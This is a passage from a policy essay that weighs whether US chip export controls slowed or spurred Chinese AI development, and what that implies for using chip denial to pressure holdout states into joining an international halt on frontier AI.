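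### What a lag can prove

As with Soviet mainframes, a steady lag means that the follower is improving at the leader's pace, and in AI that pace has risen. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that models trained to reason step by step appeared (nostalgebraist, 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*). OpenAI's data suggest another acceleration in 2026. After the first stage of training, its models' error in predicting text had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). This is one company's result on its own code, and the models' usefulness need not be rising seven times faster as well.

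To stay the same number of months behind an accelerating leader, Chinese developers had to speed up too. That is a real achievement, and it shows that the controls did not stop Chinese AI from advancing. But when the leader accelerates, a steady lag in months becomes a growing gap in capability. A follower six months behind trails by 5 points if the leader gains 10 points a year, and by 10 points if the leader gains 20.

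A shrinking lag does not show that denial helped either. Suppose a country's lag falls from twelve months to six under denial. The record would be the same whether the lag would otherwise have fallen to three months, in which case denial made it three months longer, or stayed at twelve, in which case denial may have made it six months shorter.

In December 2026, Amazon's best open model was almost three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's, although Amazon could buy all the advanced chips it could afford. Amazon may not have been trying very hard to lead with an open model. Even so, access to chips does not by itself determine a developer's rank, and a Chinese laboratory that does well may simply have good researchers.

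The order of events is weak evidence about the effect of the chip controls. The lag peaked in May 2024, about a year and a half after the nationwide controls, and was shorter afterwards. This is consistent with early damage followed by a stronger response, but the lag would probably have peaked and then fallen without the controls too, because ChatGPT appeared less than two months after them and set off a race among Chinese developers, many of whom started well behind.

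### DeepSeek and the argument from scarcity

The best-known argument that technology denial sped up Chinese AI is that laboratories learned to do more with each chip because they had too few. Its main example is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Meta had used about eleven times as many, 30.84 million, on the more powerful H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B.

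DeepSeek saved computing power in several ways. Its model is a "mixture of experts", in which only a small part of the network processes each piece of text. The model also compresses the data it stores about earlier text, and does much of its arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers.

The comparison with Meta somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage. The 2.788 million hours cover only the final run, not the experiments that led to the design. Llama 3.1 used its whole network for every piece of text, which took a lot of computation by the standards of the time. Mistral, a French company that was free to buy advanced chips, had already released mixture-of-experts models by April 2024.

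A fairer test is whether developers with plenty of chips get less capability from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI has estimates for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and for Chinese models with training runs of about the same size.

| Model | Training operations | Capabilities Index (range of uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 (139.2–148.2) |
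| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 (135.3–148.0) |

The Chinese models are slightly ahead, but the ranges overlap. Chinese developers may have been a little more efficient in mid-2025, but by far less than a factor of eleven. OpenAI had also put more effort into its closed models, whose efficiency is harder for outsiders to measure.

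The prices of using the models suggest a similar conclusion. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above it. A company can sell at a loss, so low prices do not prove that it uses few chips.

Scarcity may still have changed what Chinese researchers worked on. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted papers on saving computing power or memory. After the controls of October 2022, the number with Chinese authors grew relative to the number with American authors. But China was also publishing more AI research of every kind. If Chinese papers on efficiency rose from 1,000 to 2,000 a quarter and American ones from 1,000 to 1,200, each in proportion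 to the country's total AI output, the study's measure would show a relative Chinese gain of 800 papers even though neither country had changed its emphasis.

More efficient methods also make chips more valuable. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with an invented example in which a mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in one 100,000 times larger. With the same methods and more chips, DeepSeek could have trained a better model. The controls could have brought DeepSeek's models forward only if scarcity led to discoveries that would otherwise have come much later, and if those discoveries were worth more than the missing chips. I know of no evidence strong enough to show this,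 and companies with plenty of chips have used similar methods, which counts against it.

### What Chinese laboratories got from abroad

DeepSeek-V3 is also a poor example of what a country can do without foreign chips. As Jin and colleagues point out, DeepSeek trained both V3 and its successor R1 on the H800, one of the chips Nvidia designed to fall just under the 2022 limits. H800s already in China kept working after Washington extended the limits to cover them. DeepSeek's success is therefore evidence of what a developer can do when export controls still let good American chips through.

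Other Chinese developers had foreign computing power too. Until the November 2026 rule, they could rent advanced chips in data centres abroad with few restrictions. Some also used chips that had entered China illegally. A short lag in AI models therefore partly reflects how much American technology Chinese developers could still use.

Ideas cross borders more easily than chips. Chinese researchers read the same papers as everyone else, and Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers heavily used open US models. A follower also learns from a rival's product that a goal is achievable, so it can avoid using scarce computing power on goals that are not.

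Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a better one (distillation). American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this without permission. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that the suspicion grew in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic had strengthened its defences and Chinese developers went more than two months without a major release. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3 improved because of its own changes to the model's architecture. 佘 adds that Moonshot released the better K3.1 Pro despite the new defences.

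This is some evidence that Moonshot does not depend entirely on distillation, but Moonshot could have collected training data earlier, and the defences may not work very well. A lab can also design its own architecture and still train on another model's outputs. To the extent that distillation helped, it shortened the lag for a reason unrelated to Chinese effort under technology denial, and distillation alone cannot put a follower ahead.

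### Copies of open repositories

Denial might instead have helped Chinese AI by pushing developers towards open models, which no foreign government can easily cut off. Jin and colleagues looked for evidence of this on GitHub, a website where programmers share code in folders called repositories. They counted how often developers copied a repository to work on it themselves in the five weeks around each of four American policy events. These were the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export control rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

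Around these events, developers the study associates with China made 0.143 more copies per language-model repository each week, while those it associates with the United States made 0.012 more. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra copy per repository every seven or eight weeks.

The study infers a developer's country from the time of day, assigning every copy made before 18:00 to China and the rest to the United States. If these times are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes copies made throughout the European working day and during the morning on the American east coast.

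The timing of the events also makes the results harder to interpret. The study measures changes from the week before each event, and the week before the rules of 7 October 2022 included China's National Day holiday. Copying would have risen when people went back to work, even without the new rules. The release of DeepSeek-V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rules gave Chinese developers another reason to be active. Jin and colleagues also compare language-model repositories with other kinds, which should remove some of the holiday effect, but the figure of 0.131 does not include that correction.

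Even if the controls caused the whole difference, it would show that Chinese developers turned their work towards open models. The number of copied repositories is a weak measure of that work, because copying takes a few seconds and the developer may be copying an American project or never use the copy. It also does not measure whether the best Chinese model arrived sooner.

The study also suggests that wider participation matters least at the frontier. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official model releases with 1,792 versions that other developers had adapted from them. The best of these versions often matched or beat the originals, but their advantage shrank as model size increased. Openness may spread Chinese AI widely, and make it harder to cut off, without producing the most capable system any sooner. China had favoured open and collaborative innovation since its 2015 Internet Plus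 strategy, so the controls did not create the policy.

### How tightly chips bind

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as better algorithms or data that reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If most progress comes this way, a shortage of chips might matter less than the controls' designers hoped.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, lends some support to this view in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that figure includes the later stages of training, though a commenter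 there notes that the largest Claude models may have needed more.

China has enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about a thousand trillion operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, about 32,000 H100s could complete the run in three months. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the run would occupy less than 2 per cent of them.

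Kaplan's account also weakens the argument from scarcity. Anthropic faced no technology denial, yet it made most of its progress by using computing power better. Every developer wants more capability from its chips, so engineers have a reason to be efficient even when no government restricts their supply.

However, Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by testing many ideas, most of which fail, and each test uses chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, in which the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

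(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

The exponents are assumptions, but they show how much a shortage of computing power could matter. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power and equally good staff would progress about 35 per cent as fast. If it had to discover everything for itself, it would fall almost eight months further behind every year. To keep up, it would need between six and seven times as much research labour.

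Chinese laboratories have had much less computing power than American ones for years, but they have not fallen behind at anything like that rate. The formula may exaggerate the importance of chips. A more likely explanation is that Chinese laboratories do not have to discover everything themselves. They can learn which ideas are worth testing from published research, open models and the success of American products, and then use their chips on the ideas that work.

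If this is right, a shortage of chips hurts a country much less when it is following than when it is trying to lead. Chinese developers could stay a few months behind for a long time and still find it very hard to overtake the leader, because a leader has nobody to copy and must use its own chips on experiments that fail. Chinese developers also need chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for research.

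## What this means for pressuring a state to join an AI halt

The evidence so far comes from a race in which the United States denies China chips while American developers keep advancing. Some researchers want a group of states to stop developing more capable AI and to deny chips to any state that refuses to join. That state would be trying to catch up to a fixed frontier, which changes what denial has to achieve.

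### What the halt proposals say about holdouts

Draft treaties of this kind date back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has since drafted another. MIRI argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like today's methods.

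*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. That limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1. Inspectors would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and members would stop research into better general-purpose AI and better AI chips.

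Coalition members would by default deny AI chips, and the machines that make them, to states outside the coalition. Those states could still rent monitored chips inside the coalition, though Scher and colleagues say members could ban that too. If denial failed, members could turn to sanctions, then to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to military strikes on data centres. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it.

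In a separate post about holdouts, MIRI adds inducements, such as access to the coalition's computing power for harmless uses. The post also lists ways a holdout could undermine a halt, such as hiring away AI researchers or finding algorithms that need fewer chips. Neither the post nor the draft discusses whether denial would make a holdout try harder.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, do not propose a halt, and they reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain great powers, and intend chip denial mainly for terrorists and small pariah states. They note that China spends as much on chipmaking each year as the American CHIPS Act provided in total, but they treat this as a reason for Western countries to build factories and do not discuss whether the controls raised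 that spending.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes ways for a coalition to pressure non-members before most of the world has joined, including export controls on AI hardware and software and limits on importing non-members' AI services. The coalition would aim to stop the superpowers too, so the holdout might be the United States, in which case frontier AI would keep advancing.

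### A frozen frontier

A coalition pressing a state to join an AI halt needs to know how long that state would take to get enough chips to reach a dangerous level of capability. Analysts of the AI race often compare the two sides' computing power. *The economics of compute export controls* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that, without chip exports, the United States has 21 to 49 times China's share of the AI computing power produced in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales could reduce that to 1.2 times. This ratio matters if the leader plans to use its advantage, but once the leader stops, the holdout no longer has to match it in chips.

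Suppose a holdout is eight months behind, roughly the lag CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and AI becomes dangerous at the level where the coalition stopped. If the holdout advances at *s* times its old pace, it reaches that level after 8/*s* months. If the leader instead continues at the old pace, the holdout catches up only if *s* is above 1, and does so after 8/(*s* − 1) months.

| Effect of denial on the holdout's pace | Draws level with a moving leader | Reaches a frozen frontier |
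|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 8 months |
| Halves it | Never | 16 months |
| Raises it by a quarter | 32 months | 6.4 months |

Denial that halves the rival's pace keeps the leader ahead for good in a race, but it gives the coalition only eight more months in a halt. A backlash also matters less in a halt, because the coalition loses only 1.6 months, whereas in a race a backlash would eventually erase the leader's lead.

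If these were the only two possible results, denial would lengthen the expected wait unless the chance of a backlash was above about 83 per cent. A backlash of this size would also be hard to achieve, because a holdout whose conversion had halved would need two and a half times its old effort to arrive in 6.4 months. With 40 per cent more effort, as in the earlier example, it would take 11.4 months. The later surge in the time-horizon model would come years too late to help it.

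The coalition might also stop well before AI becomes dangerous. If AI would become dangerous only after another year of progress past the frontier, a holdout at an unchanged pace would need 20 months instead of eight to reach that point. It would probably take much longer, because it would have nobody to copy past the frontier. By Tadepalli's formula, a holdout with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take about 34 months to make that extra year of progress. Stopping early could therefore gain the coalition more time than denying chips.

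### Algorithms, existing chips and secret work

Better algorithms could bring these dates forward. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 10^26 operations and the holdout can manage only 10^25. At that rate, the holdout could manage the run in about 25 months without any new chips. If the ban on research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the wait would be 5.7 years. But a ban cannot recall papers and open models already public, and one invention can equal years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

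Denial also leaves the holdout with the chips it already has. If China stayed out, it could pass the draft's limit in less than a day with 32,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three months. MIRI expects holdouts' stocks to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete, which is plausible for most countries but doubtful for China. If chips last five years, a stock equivalent to 2 million H100s loses 400,000 a year. Huawei's 2026 output that doesn't depend on foreign memory is about 500,000, although the company that manufactures its chips still needs foreign machines and parts.

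The coalition could also misjudge the starting point. If the holdout had a secret model three months ahead of its best public one, the three dates would be 5, 10 and 4 months. Coalition members might also cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause even if everyone complies, so the later a secret project began, the less time it would need to reach the frozen frontier.

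A small breach of technology controls can be enough when a state only needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) recounts that Soviet submarines became twenty times quieter after the Soviet Union obtained nine machines for $17 million. The US Defense Department estimated that compensating for this would cost $30 billion. A state that refuses to join an AI halt may need only one large shipment of chips, whereas a rival in an AI race needs new ones every year to keep up.

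### When effort produces no capability

Even if denial works and the holdout spends heavily on chips without getting near the frontier, the coalition may find that state harder to recruit than before.

One reason is domestic politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how American companies and officials use the race with China as an argument against regulating AI. OpenAI, for instance, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Americans found this argument persuasive even though nobody had cut off their chips, and it would be easier to make in a country that had lost its supplies. A government that has spent years calling self-reliance a matter of survival would also find it awkward to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

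Industry may resist too. MIRI expects AI companies in holdout states to lobby against joining because they hope to profit from more capable systems. Denial would give chipmakers a reason to do the same. Under the MIRI draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so if China joined late, Nvidia could again compete with Huawei there. The draft would also ban research into better AI chips and let the coalition cap production, so companies that had just built a chip industry would have to stop developing it.

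Chinese AI developers have the opposite interest because the chip shortage hurts them, and they might welcome an agreement that guaranteed them a supply. So far, however, Beijing has usually put the chipmakers first.

The effort also builds capacity that may matter later. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China was trying to localize nearly every major part of the chip supply chain. In the time-horizon model, the denied state came out ahead after almost twelve years. That is probably too late to affect a race to superintelligence, but it could matter during the halt MIRI wants, which could last for decades.

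A second supply chain would weaken the coalition. Inspectors could not monitor it, and a state that made its own chips would have less reason to join for access to them. Scher and colleagues worry about a state that joins, builds chip factories and then withdraws. A state that built factories under an embargo would pose much the same problem.

### Whether a delay is enough

Denial may only need to slow the holdout until it signs. Scher and colleagues would give members 120 days to find their chip clusters and bring them under monitoring. If the holdout had to finish this before it reached the frontier, about four months would remain for talks if its progress continued at the same pace, twelve months if denial halved that pace, and less than two and a half if a backlash sped it up.

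The best policy therefore depends on how long the talks would take. If they took a year, only successful denial would leave enough time. If they took three months, the coalition could succeed without denial, and a backlash against denial would ruin its chances. Past talks suggest even a year is optimistic. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. Governments that feared extinction might move much faster, especially if they had a draft treaty ready.

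Denial delays a holdout far longer if the holdout starts further behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while if both countries paused, the next state would take perhaps a couple of years. With a lag of 24 months, halving the holdout's pace adds two years, and a backlash that raises its pace by a quarter removes about five months. China's membership in the coalition would also remove the most likely alternative supplier of chips. Denial therefore seems much better suited to enforcing a halt that China has joined than to forcing China to join one.

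Members must also accept a wait before they can leave the halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a lagging outsider that obtains enough chips to catch up with the leading members, and argues that members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. It notes that a four-month notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 earlier agreements. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and a departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters. Under that draft, a member that gave notice on the day a holdout began an eight-month effort to catch up would still be bound when the holdout succeeded. These terms make it harder to abandon the halt in a panic, but they also leave members relying on technology denial and the threat of force.

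A few months matter more if superintelligence is close. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) defends looser chip controls partly on the ground that AI progress had plateaued. AI has since progressed much too fast for that premise to hold.

### How far the chip controls are a guide

The United States kept racing to develop AI while it restricted China's access to chips, so Chinese officials had good reason to think the aim was to keep their country behind. A coalition that had stopped its own development could truthfully say it was asking others to accept the same limits. This might reduce the resentment that drives some of a restricted state's extra effort. But a halt would also give a holdout an incentive that China has never had, because the holdout could take the lead just by continuing. I don't think we can tell from the chip controls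 which effect would be stronger.

They are a better guide to conversion, which would probably be lower for a holdout than it has been for China. Chinese developers could still get some American chips and copy new American ideas, but a halting coalition would stop producing those ideas. If the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for any outsider to make state-of-the-art AI chips. Most holdouts would also have far less money and fewer engineers than China. China's record is therefore closer to the worst case for a coalition than to the typical one.

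Nuclear weapons are in one respect a closer precedent, because the aim was to keep states below a fixed level. Scholars disagree about how well denial worked there. R. Scott Kemp argues that governments rely too much on restricting access to sensitive technology and that this is failing to stop the spread of nuclear weapons (reported in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, replies in effect that we mostly see the failures. A state that would give in to sanctions has little reason to start a weapons programme, so those that end up under sanctions are mostly the stubborn ones. The same bias could affect what we learn from China, which was already committed to making its own chips years before the controls.

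Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, compared policies for stopping nuclear programmes and found that some of the most prominent coercive ones carried the greatest risk of backfiring, while offers of lasting cooperation had the best prospects. China would have reason to doubt such an offer after eight years in which the United States granted and withdrew permission to sell it chips. The MIRI draft only partly addresses that doubt. Transfers of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both countries, so the United States could keep blocking sales of EUV machines to China even after China joined. But China could also veto American purchases and any other decision by the coalition's council.
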